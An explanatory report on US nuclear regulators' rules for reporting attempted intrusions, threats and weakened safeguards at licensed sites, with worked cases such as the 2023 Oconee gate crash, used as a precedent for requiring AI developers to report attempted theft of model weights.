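# Reporting attempted intrusions and weakened safeguards: nuclear security rules and the theft of AI model weights

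## What is a nuclear security event, and why compare it with an attack on AI model weights?

In United States regulation, a nuclear security event is an act, attempt, threat or security failure that the operator of a civilian nuclear facility must report to the federal government or record in its own files, even if nobody is hurt and nothing goes missing. A stranger's attempt to climb into the fenced part of a power plant is a security event even if the stranger gives up. A camera failure can also be one if the operator is too slow to post a guard in the camera's place and an intruder could have passed unseen.

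The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that receives these reports, has collected them for decades. Developers of advanced AI now face a related problem. Their models are stored as files of numbers called model weights, and a thief who copies the files has the model. Lawmakers have only begun to decide what developers must report about attempts to copy them. Nuclear rules have long required reports of failed thefts, so they are a natural precedent to examine.

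### The NRC, its licensees and what they guard

The NRC's tasks include issuing licences, conducting inspections, enforcing regulations and planning for incidents (NRC, 2026). A company needs an NRC licence to run a civilian reactor or make reactor fuel, and the licence comes with security duties. Companies that hold a licence, called licensees, are responsible for guarding the sites, which the NRC does not do. They maintain their own security forces, some of them heavily armed. The final rule that reorganised event reporting also let certain licensees apply to equip their guards with machine guns (NRC, 2023).

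The reporting rules cover much more than power stations. They apply to working reactors, reactors being decommissioned, research reactors, fuel plants, stores of spent fuel, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control. They also apply to the more sensitive materials when they are transported by road.

All these licensees guard against radiological sabotage and the theft or diversion of special nuclear material, two dangers that the NRC (2026) restates in its latest proposal to amend the rules. Sabotage here means damage that could release radiation. Special nuclear material is plutonium and certain forms of uranium usable in reactors or weapons, and "diversion" means that someone with authorised access quietly moves it out of its proper use. The NRC grades the material by type and quantity into Categories I to III. Category I,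 the highest, starts at roughly five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or two kilograms of plutonium. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a weapon, so sabotage is the main concern there. At the few plants that handle Category I material, theft is at least as great a concern as sabotage.

### From the outer fence to the target set

Licensees lay out their sites in rings, so that an attacker has to defeat several barriers and the guards gain time at each. At a power reactor, the first serious obstacle is usually a vehicle barrier, which keeps a truck bomb at a distance. The next is the protected area, the fenced part of the site where guards control who enters. The vital areas are inside it and hold equipment whose loss could release radiation. Sites with the more dangerous grades of special nuclear material also have material access areas,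 where that material is kept. *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023), now in force and published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, ties many reporting duties to these boundaries. For example, licensees must report when an unauthorised person enters a protected area or attempts to.

A target set is a list of equipment or operator actions that attackers would have to defeat together to cause serious damage. It has no fence of its own. If either of two pumps can keep a reactor core cool, for example, the two pumps form a target set, and the guards succeed if one of them survives. Engineers work out these combinations in advance, and the licensee positions its guards accordingly. A licensee must therefore report a newly discovered weakness that could stop it from protecting a target set, whether or not any attacker knows of it.

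The arrangement depends on a security plan that the NRC has approved, without which it would be hard to say what counts as a security failure. An authorised guard may carry a rifle inside the protected area, but the same rifle lying in a corridor is a reportable event, because the plan specifies which weapons belong on the site and the rule requires them to be with authorised staff or in authorised storage. Similarly, when an alarm fails, the licensee must put a compensatory measure (a temporary substitute, such as a posted guard) in place by a deadline. Both the licensee and the inspector can check whether that happened.

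### Safeguards, security and safety

"Safeguards" has two meanings in nuclear policy, and they have little to do with each other in practice. Internationally, the word refers to the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that governments are not turning civilian material into weapons. There the suspect is the state. In NRC rules, safeguards are the measures that protect plants and material from thieves and saboteurs, and the suspect is an intruder or a disloyal employee. The section that governed reporting until 2023, the NRC's *Reporting of safeguards events*, concerned only the domestic kind. (AI companies have added a further usage, for the filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The domestic nuclear sense is the one meant here unless the text says otherwise.)

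A nuclear event is a security event rather than a safety event if a person without authority caused it. A pump failure, for example, is a safety event if a bearing wore out and a security event if someone tampered with the pump. Licensees report the two under different regulations. For safety events, the eCFR has the *Licensee event report system* for power reactors and a list of "reportable safety events", *Appendix A to Part 70*, for fuel facilities. The first item on that list, in the copy on the legal website FindLaw, is an inadvertent nuclear criticality, a chain reaction that nobody intended. Under the security rules, an accidental criticality is a security event if it results from unauthorised operation or tampering at a Category I facility, even though the physics may be identical.

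Intent matters because an attacker, unlike a worn bearing, may learn from earlier attempts and try another plant after failing at one. Even a failed attack therefore gives information about what could come next. Security events also include cases with no attacker, such as the uncompensated camera. The reason for reporting those is closer to the one used in safety, which is that a barrier was missing and only luck prevented harm.

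### How the reporting rule changed, and which text is in force

For decades, the duty to report came from two linked texts in Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 73). Section 73.71 set out who had to report and how. The version in force until 2023 dated from June 1987, though the NRC amended it several times. The NRC's *Appendix G to Part 73* listed the events to report. Its first entry covered any event in which there was "reason to believe" that a person had committed, attempted or credibly threatened a theft of special nuclear material, so a licensee had to report an attempted theft even without proof. The licensee had one hour from discovery to notify the NRC and 60 days to follow up in writing.

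After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC asked licensees to voluntarily report more than this, including imminent attacks and suspicious activity such as apparent surveillance of a site. The NRC later found that licensees were inconsistent in what suspicious activity they reported and how quickly, and gave this as a reason for making such reports compulsory.

The NRC first proposed changes to the notification rules in October 2006, as part of a larger package on reactor security, but left them out of the final version in 2009. They had become tied to new powers over guards' weapons, and those powers could not take effect until the NRC had published firearms guidelines. The NRC issued a new proposal on 3 February 2011 and later supplemented it twice. In December 2013 the staff asked to move the reporting of cyberattacks into a separate rule, which the NRC finished in 2015. The final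 rule on physical security events appeared in the Federal Register on 14 March 2023 (88 FR 15864), twelve years after the 2011 proposal. It took effect on 13 April 2023, and licensees had until 8 January 2024 to comply.

The NRC's main complaint about the old scheme was that every notifiable event had the same one-hour deadline, however serious it was. The 2023 rule set deadlines from 15 minutes to eight hours, depending on the seriousness of the event. It also required reporting of actual and imminent attacks. The rule kept the "reason to believe" test but removed the word "credible" from the part about threats.

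The NRC's 2023 notice "removes and reserves" the two older texts, section 73.71 and appendix G, which means that their places in the code are kept but left empty. The NRC's *Appendix G to Part 73* (2023) now contains only a heading, the word "reserved" and a citation. Old copies can still mislead readers. FindLaw has a full text of section 73.71 marked as current in January 2025, a year after licensees had to comply with its replacement. The provisions now in force are sections 73.1200, 73.1205, 73.1210 and 73.1215, which make up Subpart T of Part 73.

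These rules may change. On 23 May 2025, *Executive Order 14300* (Trump, 2025) directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale, including revising reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The order allowed nine months for proposals and 18 months for final rules, making the final deadline 23 November 2026. In March 2026 officials still expected to meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), although the security proposal had already missed its February deadline. The NRC's web page on the programme gave 18 May as the date for that proposal, but it came out on 26 June (91 FR 38928), with comments due by 27 July. Among many other changes, it would loosen the event notification rules.

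The June 2026 proposal has not become law. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker built from the NRC's own planning data and last updated on 1 September, lists 12 January 2027 as the date for the final security rule. Two weeks after that update, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). At the end of October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on reactor designs that other departments had already tested, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The November deadline has passed, and the latest published schedule puts completion of the security rule still some weeks away. As of early December 2026,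 licensees must still follow Subpart T as the NRC issued it in 2023, with minor later additions such as cross-references to a new licensing scheme for advanced reactors.

Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, considers the NRC's political independence compromised, partly because the agency must now send regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh disagrees and says the NRC still makes its own decisions and takes responsibility for them.

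### What model weights are, and why a failed theft might matter

A large AI model produces its output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers that go into the multiplications. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, until the model's outputs become useful. Nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up only two terabytes, which fits on a single disk that anyone can buy.

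Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them secret and let customers use the model only through the company's own servers, where staff can monitor use, block dangerous requests and close accounts. These controls don't apply to a stolen copy. Anyone who has one can run it on suitable hardware without further permission, and can train it further so that it no longer refuses requests.

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it, also differs from the theft of an object. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. Recovery is also harder to confirm. Under NRC rules, a licensee that loses a shipment of Category I material must call within an hour of discovering the loss, and again within an hour of finding the shipment. A developer could not report stolen model weights as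 recovered in the same way, because police might seize a disk but could not establish that it held the only copy. Nor can the developer change the stolen weights remotely, as it could cancel a stolen password. A stolen model does lose some of its value as better ones appear, whereas plutonium keeps for thousands of years, but this helps little in the first months, when the copy is closest to the best available.

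The NRC's reasoning about suspicious activity suggests that AI developers should have to report failed attempts to steal model weights. In its 2023 rule, the NRC argues that attackers usually go through predictable stages, such as gathering intelligence and watching the target, and that reports from those stages give the authorities their best chance to intervene. If a successful theft of weights can't be undone, a warning is most useful before one succeeds, especially to other developers whom the same attacker may try next. Failed attempts are also harder to confirm on a computer network than at a physical site. Guards can often see that someone climbing a fence did not get in, but an intruder in a network may have copied files and erased the traces. A company's conclusion that nothing was lost can therefore be a guess, and the company has the most to gain from believing it. If developers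 had to report only confirmed thefts, a company could rely on that guess and report nothing.

There are also serious objections to the comparison. Few people try to break into a reactor site, while automated programs probe any large company's network around the clock, and reporting every probe would make the useful reports hard to find. A written account of how an attack nearly worked is itself worth stealing. And an NRC licensee measures its failures against a plan that a regulator has approved, whereas an AI developer has no such licence and mostly sets its own standard. Nuclear practice is most relevant to the first objection, because NRC licensees do not report everything either. They telephone the agency about some attempts within minutes or hours, and record lesser matters in a log that stays on the site.

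## Which attempts must a nuclear site report, and how fast?

Under the old rule, a licensee had one hour to report any event that appendix G required it to telephone to the NRC. The appendix's first entry applied when there was "reason to believe" that a person had committed, attempted or credibly threatened any of three acts: theft or diversion of special nuclear material, significant physical damage to a reactor or to certain other facilities and shipments, or interruption of a reactor's normal operation by tampering.

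In the rest of appendix G, the NRC was less consistent about attempts. Licensees had to report contraband, mostly unauthorised guns, explosives and incendiaries, within an hour, whether someone had brought it into the protected area or only tried to. For people, the list named only "actual entry". A licensee therefore had to report an intruder who climbed over the fence within an hour, but not one who tried and failed, unless it had reason to believe that the climber had come to steal or do damage. Otherwise it recorded the attempt in its log, under a catch-all entry for acts that could make the site's security less effective than the licensee had promised in its plan.

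The gap was narrower in practice, because the NRC published a guide in 1987 with examples of what it expected licensees to report. The events to report within an hour included an assault on a reactor, even if the attackers never got through the perimeter, and the discovery of a forged badge. If someone climbing the fence was "obviously a child", the attempt required neither a call nor a log entry. An adult's attempt presumably required at least a log entry, and whether it also required a call depended on what the guards thought the climber wanted.

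The guide counted a threat as credible only if there was physical evidence, supporting information from somewhere other than the threat itself, or a specific group claiming responsibility. An anonymous bomb threat followed by a search that found nothing met none of these conditions, so the licensee only had to log it, unless it was one of a series.

### The current deadlines

Before 1987, according to the NRC's *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024), licensees had to telephone within either one hour or 24 hours, depending on the event. In 1987 the NRC moved more events into the one-hour group and replaced the 24-hour calls with log entries, which left one hour as the only deadline for calls. The 2023 rule went back to setting call deadlines by seriousness, with four deadlines instead of the earlier two.

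The 2024 document is the guide to the current rule, and most of the examples below come from it. It describes what the NRC's staff will accept as compliance, but it isn't binding, and licensees may comply in other ways. It is the second guide to the rule in 18 months, because licensees found apparent inconsistencies in the first when they tried to apply it. The NRC has posted draft replacements for this guide and for its companion on suspicious activity, both dated 23 June 2026. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the NRC's pending proposal, describes a general move from prescriptive rules to performance-based ones. Start dates under the current rule also varied by site. A Federal Register notice lists exemptions that the NRC granted from parts of the 2023 rule, including one for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland.

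The shortest deadline is 15 minutes. It applies when a licensee starts a security response to an imminent or actual hostile action, or when the police or another government body warn it to expect one within 12 hours. In the guide, the NRC defines a hostile action as one involving force used to damage a facility, steal material, take hostages or intimidate the licensee into breaking the terms of its licence. The definition excludes protests and civil disobedience. The examples include unauthorised gunfire inside the protected area, a successful forced entry, and the kidnapping of a worker's family to coerce the worker.

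The caller need only give the name of the site, the type of attack, and whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The site may call the local police and start its defence first, even if that makes the call to the NRC late. The deadline is short mainly to protect other sites. An attack on one plant may be the first of several, and an early call lets the NRC alert other licensees and the Department of Homeland Security in time to prepare. Only power reactors, plants with Category I material, and stores of spent fuel or high-level waste have this deadline. For research reactors and hot cells, the shortest deadline is an hour.

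Licensees must still report theft and serious damage within one hour, and the test for reporting is almost unchanged. A licensee must call if it has reason to believe that a person has committed, attempted or threatened the theft of special nuclear material, significant physical damage to a power reactor or another sensitive site, or tampering that interrupts a reactor's operation. It must also call within an hour if officials warn of an attack that is more than 12 hours away or at an unknown time.

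The one-hour duty applies even to the theft of a small amount. In *New Physical Security Event Notification and Suspicious Activity Reporting Rule*, a set of slides, NRC security specialist Reed (2023) explains that the rule's categories refer to the amount a site holds, and that the theft or attempted theft of any of it is reportable. The 2024 guide is a little narrower, with examples that start at the smallest graded quantity, such as 15 grams of plutonium taken from a site that holds two kilograms.

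An older rule on accounting for nuclear material, section 74.11 of the same title, makes the difference less important. It requires licensees to report within one hour any loss, theft or attempted theft of special nuclear material. It applies to anyone who holds at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or contained uranium-235. The NRC therefore imposes two separate one-hour duties to report attempted theft, one in its security rules and one in its accounting rules.

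The eCFR's *Notification of physical security events* (2023), the current text, gives a licensee four hours to report "the attempted access of an unauthorized person" to a protected area, a vital area or a similar zone. Appendix G lacked this entry. Actual access has the same deadline. The four-hour list also covers the actual or attempted introduction of contraband, which used to be on the one-hour list. It ends with some broad entries. One covers any event connected with the site's security programme that the licensee has reported to the police, if no other entry applies. Another covers a police response likely to bring questions from the press, except for minor incidents such as traffic accidents. Licensees have eight hours to report less serious tampering and security failures that they did not compensate for in time.

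Shipments have similar deadlines. An attempt to get into a truck carrying spent fuel, for example, must be reported within four hours, as must an attempt to get into a protected area.

The table compares the old and new deadlines for a power reactor.

| Event | Before January 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack, imminent or under way | 1 hour (15 minutes under voluntary guidance after 2001) | 15 minutes |
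| Theft of nuclear material, actual or attempted | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Major damage to the reactor, actual or attempted | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Isolated bomb threat with no evidence behind it | Log within 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Unauthorised person enters the protected area | 1 hour | 4 hours, or 15 minutes if by force |
| Unauthorised person tries to enter and fails | Log within 24 hours, unless an assault or an attempt at theft or sabotage | 4 hours |
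| Forged badge | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Unauthorised gun brought in, or an attempt to do so | 1 hour | 4 hours, or log only if there was no harmful intent |
| Surveillance and other suspicious activity | Voluntary | 4 hours |
| Failed safeguard with no substitute in time | 1 hour | 8 hours |

The NRC presents the new deadlines as a relief for licensees, who usually have longer to call than before. The effect on reporting failed attempts is mixed, because licensees have more time to report a smuggled gun or a forged badge but must now call about failed entries, empty threats and surveillance, which used to require a log entry at most.

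The deadline for reporting a bomb threat changed because the NRC dropped the word "credible". Under the old wording, people at the site had to judge whether a threat was credible before they knew whether to report it. NRC staff concluded that a licensee may not have the means to do that within 15 minutes or an hour, so it should report the threat at once and withdraw the report if the police or intelligence agencies later discount the threat.

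An attempt at theft, unauthorized entry or bringing in contraband has the same reporting deadline as a success. A licensee can therefore report the event before it knows whether the attempt succeeded, and it gets no extra time by deciding early that an intruder failed.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. A licensee must report a successful forced entry within 15 minutes, but may have four hours to report a failed attempt if the guards did not have to start a full security response. The deadline for tampering depends on its consequences: one hour if it shuts down a reactor, four hours if it only threatens the protection of a target set, and eight hours if it does neither. Read literally, the one-hour and eight-hour entries both cover a failed attempt to shut down the reactor. For such overlaps, the guide's general advice is to use the shortest deadline that applies.

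### When the clock starts, and who judges intent

All these deadlines except some of the 15-minute ones run from the time of discovery, which is when a "cognizant individual" observes, identifies or hears of the event. A cognizant individual is someone whose position, experience or training should enable them to recognise that the event harms security. The NRC expects licensees to give this role to a supervisor or manager, though they may choose others. The time of discovery can therefore be later than when a guard first notices something odd, and any delay before the guard tells the supervisor doesn't count towards the deadline.

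The licensee may investigate an event after the reporting period starts, but this does not extend the deadline. It must decide by then whether the event is reportable. If it is still unsure, the NRC advises it to call anyway, because it can retract the report later. The option to retract gives the licensee less reason to delay reporting a doubtful case.

The guide gives many examples of attempts but no definition. An attempted entry under the rule is an attempt to enter the protected area or another controlled zone further in. Around the protected area there is usually a wider stretch of company land, the owner-controlled area, with roads, car parks and sometimes woods. Entering this outer area, or trying to, does not require a security notification. In the guide's example, a hunter wanders in during hunting season, and the licensee doesn't even have to log the visit, only consider whether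 it was suspicious.

Intent affects whether some events must be reported. The entries on unauthorised access contain no test of motive, so a licensee that catches someone climbing the inner fence no longer has to work out why before deciding whether to call. For contraband and tampering, the guide allows for honest mistakes, such as a technician turning the wrong valve or a visitor forgetting what is in a bag. If the licensee concludes within the deadline that there was no malevolent intent, it records the event instead of reporting it.

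The licensee reaches this conclusion by its own existing procedures, without asking the NRC first. Letting a company decide that an embarrassing event was innocent is risky, but the NRC would learn little from calls about pocket pistols that people forgot they were carrying. The time limit is a partial safeguard, since a licensee that cannot establish within four hours that the event was innocent has to report the gun.

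### Suspicious activity

Section 73.1215 covers activity that the notification rule doesn't, such as photographing the fence from a public road or asking a guard in a bar about shift changes. Its examples in the eCFR include challenges to a site's security systems, attempts to get non-public information from employees or contractors, surveillance from inside or outside the site, and aircraft flying nearby in a way that suggests reconnaissance. Uranium enrichment plants that use classified technology have a separate list that includes visitors who deliberately leave a tour group. Plants that make ordinary reactor fuel are exempt.

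The licensee has four hours from discovery to both assess the activity and report it. It may consult the local police while deciding, and doing so does not commit it to treating the activity as suspicious. It is also expected to use its knowledge of the area and the people who live there. Staff at a plant on a popular lake, for example, will know which boats belong to the regular anglers. The licensee need not report activity that appears innocent, or commercial or military flights that appear routine.

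If it does look suspicious, the licensee must call the local police first, then the nearest field office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), then the NRC, and lastly the local air traffic control tower if an aircraft was involved. The NRC is third because it can't arrest or question anyone. It uses the reports to assess threats across all the sites it licenses. Licensees must also set up contacts at the FBI office and the control tower in advance. If the police respond to the site after such a report, the licensee must also give the NRC a security notification.

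The NRC has made these reports compulsory, but according to Reed it does not intend to dispute a licensee's conclusion that a particular event was or wasn't suspicious. Its inspectors look at whether the licensee has a working programme for such reports. This policy is understandable, because if inspectors could penalise a licensee for failing to report a photographer who later proved dangerous, licensees would report every photographer, and the FBI would get far more reports than it could use. But the NRC had complained that licensees differed widely in what they reported voluntarily, and leaving the judgement to each licensee may not do much to reduce that variation.

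### A forged badge, a pistol and a drone

Suppose a woman presents a forged badge at the entrance to a protected area, and the guards turn her away. The licensee must report this within four hours because she attempted to enter without authority. Under the guide, the same deadline would apply if the guards had found the badge in a locker before anyone used it, provided that it could have let an unauthorised person in. If she had forced her way past the guards into the area, the deadline would have been 15 minutes.

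By contrast, someone who gets a genuine badge by lying, such as by hiding a criminal record or inventing an employment history, and passes the background check is not an "unauthorised person" as the NRC uses the term. The guide recommends that the licensee record the case as a weakness in its access controls, without calling the NRC. The deadline for making that record starts only once the licensee has finished assessing why the person lied. The licensee must consider a faster report only if there are signs of tampering, attempted sabotage or theft.

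This gap matters because a patient adversary might well prefer to get a job at the plant than to forge a badge. Someone who successfully lies to the vetting department gets much closer to the vital areas than someone whose forged badge is caught at the gate. The same weakness would matter at an AI company, where an employee may need only ordinary access to start copying a model.

In the second case, guards find a pistol in a contractor's bag during the search at the entrance. The old rule gave the licensee an hour to report it, and the 1987 guide allowed no exceptions. Now the requirement depends on why the pistol was there. If the contractor had been at a shooting range the day before and forgot about it, the licensee can record the event in its log. If the licensee finds signs of a plan, or cannot decide in time, it has to call within four hours. The deadline is the same if the guards find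 the pistol inside the protected area. The NRC's staff see a pistol found in the entrance search as evidence that the guards are doing their job, which may make licensees a little less reluctant to report one.

The guide treats armed delivery drivers separately. If a driver has a valid permit and declares a gun before entering, the gun is not contraband, but if the driver fails to declare it, the licensee must notify the NRC despite the permit. If the guards call the police about the contractor, the four-hour notification requirement for events reported to the police may apply even though the contractor meant no harm. The guide advises against a notification where there was no malevolent intent, but it does not explain how that advice fits with the requirement for events reported to the police.

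A drone hovering over the site normally calls for a suspicious activity report, because no person has crossed the fence and filming from the air is closer to surveillance than to entry. The licensee has four hours to work out whether the flight looks like reconnaissance and, if so, to call the police, the FBI, the NRC and the control tower, in that order. It need not report an innocent flight, such as an estate agent filming a house across the road. If the drone drops a gun inside the fence, that counts as introducing contraband, which the licensee must report within four hours under the notification rule. If the drone carries a bomb, the attack meets the definition of a hostile action and a power reactor must report it within 15 minutes, though the guards may not know which of these cases they are dealing with until the incident is over.

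### The car at Oconee

On 2 November 2023, a driver tried to crash through the exit gates of the Oconee Nuclear Station, a three-reactor plant near Seneca, South Carolina. Security staff had told the driver of the same car to leave about an hour earlier. A pop-up barrier stopped the car at around 8 p.m., according to the sheriff's spokesman, quoted by the Associated Press in Newsday's *Car crashes through gate at South Carolina nuclear plant*. The driver backed up and turned down a dirt road, where guards working for Duke Energy, the plant's operator, tried to block him in. He tried to hit them with the car, then drove through a fence and off the property.

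None of the guards was hurt, according to KEVN's *Deputies say suspect drove through nuclear station's gate* (2023). Duke said in a statement that the car had entered "an administrative gate" but that several layers of security had kept it from the plant. NTD's *Police Search for Driver Accused of Crashing Through Gates of Nuclear Plant* includes the full statement. Over the weekend, local law enforcement announced that it had arrested a 66-year-old Arkansas man, who faced a charge of attempted murder, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Man arrested in South Carolina after after-hours breach of Oconee nuclear plant* (2023).

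The NRC published Duke's brief notice of the event in its *Event Notification Report for November 03, 2023* (2023). Duke filed the notice at 3:27 p.m. on the Friday, more than 19 hours after the crash and three minutes before the sheriff held a press conference. It did so under a safety regulation, section 50.72, which requires a report when a licensee plans a news release or notifies other government agencies about an event of public concern. The notice mentions the press conference and an event "outside" the plant, which it describes as not significant for public health and safety. It does not mention a car, a barrier or an attempt to run down guards.

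No security notification appears in the same report, but Duke may still have made one, since notifications can contain protected details about a site's defences and may be kept off a public list. The old rule still applied, and it was arguable whether it required Duke to report the case. The car seems to have reached only the outer area, which would not count as an actual entry of the kind that appendix G named. But under the 1987 guide, an assault on a power reactor was a one-hour event whether or not the attacker got through the perimeter, and a driver who rams a gate and then aims at the guards comes close to that. Duke could have replied that the driver assaulted the guards and not the reactor.

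The current rule and its guide would settle more of this, but not all of it. The NRC lists an attempt to breach a required vehicle barrier with a car as an example of an event that must be reported within 15 minutes. An accidental crash that makes such a barrier less effective must be reported within an hour, and a minor bump doesn't count. The guards at Oconee could easily have told an attack from an accident, because they had already sent the driver away once. It is harder to tell whether the pop-up barrier was "required", which depends on whether Duke's security plan relies on it. Outsiders cannot check that, because the details of such plans are not public.

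Even if the barrier was not a required one, Duke would probably have had no more than four hours to report. It likely called the sheriff about the driver, and if it did, the entry for events reported to the police would apply. The driver's first visit, at seven o'clock that evening, would be considered separately. The FBI is not interested in someone who takes a wrong turn and leaves when asked, and the guards had little reason at that point to think he was anything else.

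## When must a weakened safeguard be reported if nobody has exploited it?

Licensees must also report weaknesses in their own defences, even if nobody has exploited them. Appendix G, in the copy on FindLaw, gave them one hour to report any failure, degradation or discovered vulnerability that "could allow unauthorized or undetected access" to a protected area, a vital area or a similar zone, if they had not taken compensatory measures. If they had, they only needed to log the weakness within 24 hours.

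The NRC's 1987 guide used the terms "failure" and "discovered vulnerability" broadly. A failure could be a bad procedure or a careless employee as well as a dead sensor. A discovered vulnerability was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for some time.

The guide also gave licensees a time limit to compensate for a weakened safeguard, usually ten minutes from discovery. If the alarm on a vital area door failed, the licensee had ten minutes to post an observer there, and if the lock failed, the person posted had to be armed. If someone lost a key card, the licensee had ten minutes to block the card and make sure that nobody had used it. A substitute had to do the same job as what it replaced. A sleeping guard did not count, and a simple sensor on the door's bolt could not replace a magnetic alarm because an intruder could tamper with the sensor.

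In *Reporting of Safeguards Events (Generic Letter 91-03)* (1991), a letter to power reactors and sites with the most sensitive material, the NRC wrote that many events reported by telephone had not needed a prompt report. It blamed its own guidance, some of which was unclear and some of which it now thought was wrong. The letter listed failures that licensees could log instead of reporting promptly, if they compensated for them properly. If extenuating circumstances delayed the compensation, the licensee could still log the event, provided that nobody had acted with malevolent intent, the delay had done no harm, and the licensee took steps to respond faster in future. The one-hour reporting duty was therefore milder in practice than the text of appendix G suggests.

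### The decision under the current rule

Licensees now have eight hours to report an uncompensated failure. The NRC chose this deadline, its longest, because its staff consider such failures unlikely to significantly affect a site's security. But the test for reporting has become stricter. The current rule in the eCFR applies when the licensee has not employed compensatory measures "within the required timeframe", and it makes no exception for a harmless delay. The 2024 guide, which replaced the 1991 letter, defines "uncompensated" to include cases where the licensee took measures incorrectly or the measures did not work.

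For a weakness with no sign of an intruder, the main questions are these, starting with the shortest deadlines:

1. Is it a previously unrecognised vulnerability that could prevent the licensee from carrying out its strategy for protecting a target set? If so, the licensee must call within four hours.
2. Has a power reactor suspended any of its security measures? If so, the licensee must call within four hours.
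3. Could the weakness let unauthorised people or contraband into a protected area, vital area or material access area? If so, did the licensee have an effective compensatory measure in place within the time that its security plan allows? If it did not, it must call within eight hours. If it did, it must record the event within 24 hours.
4. If the weakness could not let anyone or anything in, does it still reduce security below the level in the approved plan? If so, the licensee normally records it within 24 hours.

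The four-hour duty to report a vulnerability applies even if the licensee compensates quickly. Suppose that engineers find a drainage pipe wide enough to crawl through under the fence, and a guard covers it within minutes. The licensee would normally just log this. But if an intruder could use the pipe to reach both of the pumps in a target set before the guards could respond, the licensee must still call the NRC. The likely reason is that other sites may have the same flaw, and a guard at one plant does not protect the others. The NRC's definitions do not yet include "target set", the term the licensee must use to make this judgement, but the NRC's June 2026 proposal would add it.

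In a suspension, unlike a failure, the licensee relaxes its security on purpose. The 1987 guide's example was suspending controls during an emergency, as might happen if staff held a vital area door open for firefighters. At that time the licensee had to call only if it had not compensated for the suspension. The current four-hour entry has no such condition, so a power reactor licensee must report the suspension even if it posts a guard at the open door.

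The guide sets a one-hour deadline for a few serious breakdowns, including the loss of all the radio links that guards need to defend the site and a complete loss of power to security systems that affects the defence. The basis for this deadline is unclear, because the rule's one-hour list covers hostile acts and threats, large quantities of explosives, and official warnings of an attack, but not broken equipment. A licensee could argue for a longer deadline, but it would be safer to call within the hour and retract the report if necessary.

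### What counts as a way in

Whether a weakness "could" let someone in depends on the details. If a site's badges stop working when their owners leave, and guards must reactivate them at the gate, a badge lost off site is not reportable because a stranger could not use it. But a licensee that fails to properly supervise its badge-making equipment or access passwords may have to report this by phone within eight hours, even if nobody has misused them. The guide's eight-hour examples also include a design flaw that leaves a vehicle barrier open when the power fails.

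In the 1991 letter, the NRC applied similar reasoning to backup systems. If a security computer failed and another took over automatically without delay, the licensee did not have to report or even log the failure, because an intruder would have had no gap to use.

The duty depends on the extent of the failure, as the rules for lighting show. If some lamps go out and the light falls below the level in the plan, the licensee records the fault. If all the lighting in the protected area fails and the licensee does not compensate in time, it has eight hours to call. If the lights go out because the site's security systems have lost all power, the one-hour deadline in the guide may apply. NRC staff warned in *Reporting and Recording Safeguards Events* (2011), an early draft of the guidance, that adding or removing a single detail could move almost any of their examples to a different deadline.

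### The 24-hour record

A licensee that compensates for a weakened safeguard in time must still record the event within 24 hours of discovering it. It can use a separate security log, the corrective action programme that tracks other faults at the site, or both. If it uses the corrective action programme, it may keep sensitive details elsewhere, so that staff can follow up a fault without learning how to exploit it.

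The record must include when the event happened and when the licensee discovered it. The difference between these times shows how long the site was exposed before the licensee knew. The licensee must also describe the event, the equipment or procedures affected, any relevant environmental conditions and the compensatory measures it took.

Most of the other required details concern causes. The licensee must give the root cause and state whether human error contributed, including poor procedures or training. It must also record whether the same thing has failed before, whether earlier corrective actions were ineffective, and what it will now do and by when. The NRC accepts a good-faith effort to identify the immediate cause in place of a formal root cause analysis, which can take weeks. A licensee that doesn't know the cause after 24 hours can record that and add the cause later.

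The record is meant to let the licensee track trends. One detector failure on a stormy night may mean little. If the same detector fails in every storm, an attacker could plan to cross that stretch of fence in bad weather, even if a guard has arrived within ten minutes each time. A licensee that looked at each event separately would see only successful responses.

In 1987 the NRC also wanted to look for trends across the industry, because it thought a fault recurring at many sites might point to a general defect. Licensees therefore had to send it copies of their logs every three months. The current rule doesn't require these copies, so the NRC depends on its inspectors to notice when several sites record the same fault. This is a loss, because a licensee cannot tell from its own log that other sites have the same problem.

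Some sites do not have to keep these records. Plants that make ordinary reactor fuel, for example, must call about uncompensated failures but need not record compensated ones. The NRC explained in its final rule, *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), that the low security risk of their material did not justify the requirement.

Other licensees must currently keep the records for three years after the last entry or until the licence ends, whichever is later, so they may have to keep them for decades. The June 2026 proposal would change "later" to "earlier".

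### The catch-all

Section 73.1210(f) requires licensees to record any "threatened, attempted, or committed act" that the rest of the section does not cover and that has reduced, or could reduce, the effectiveness of the security programme below the level promised in the approved plan. The guide's examples include an authorised employee who follows a colleague through a barrier without using a badge, and guards who miss a patrol that the plan requires.

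An intruder could exploit a habit of slipping in behind colleagues or missing patrols, and the log may help staff notice that either has become common. A single event is easy to dismiss, because the employee who slipped in had permission to be there, and a missed patrol usually means that a guard was busy.

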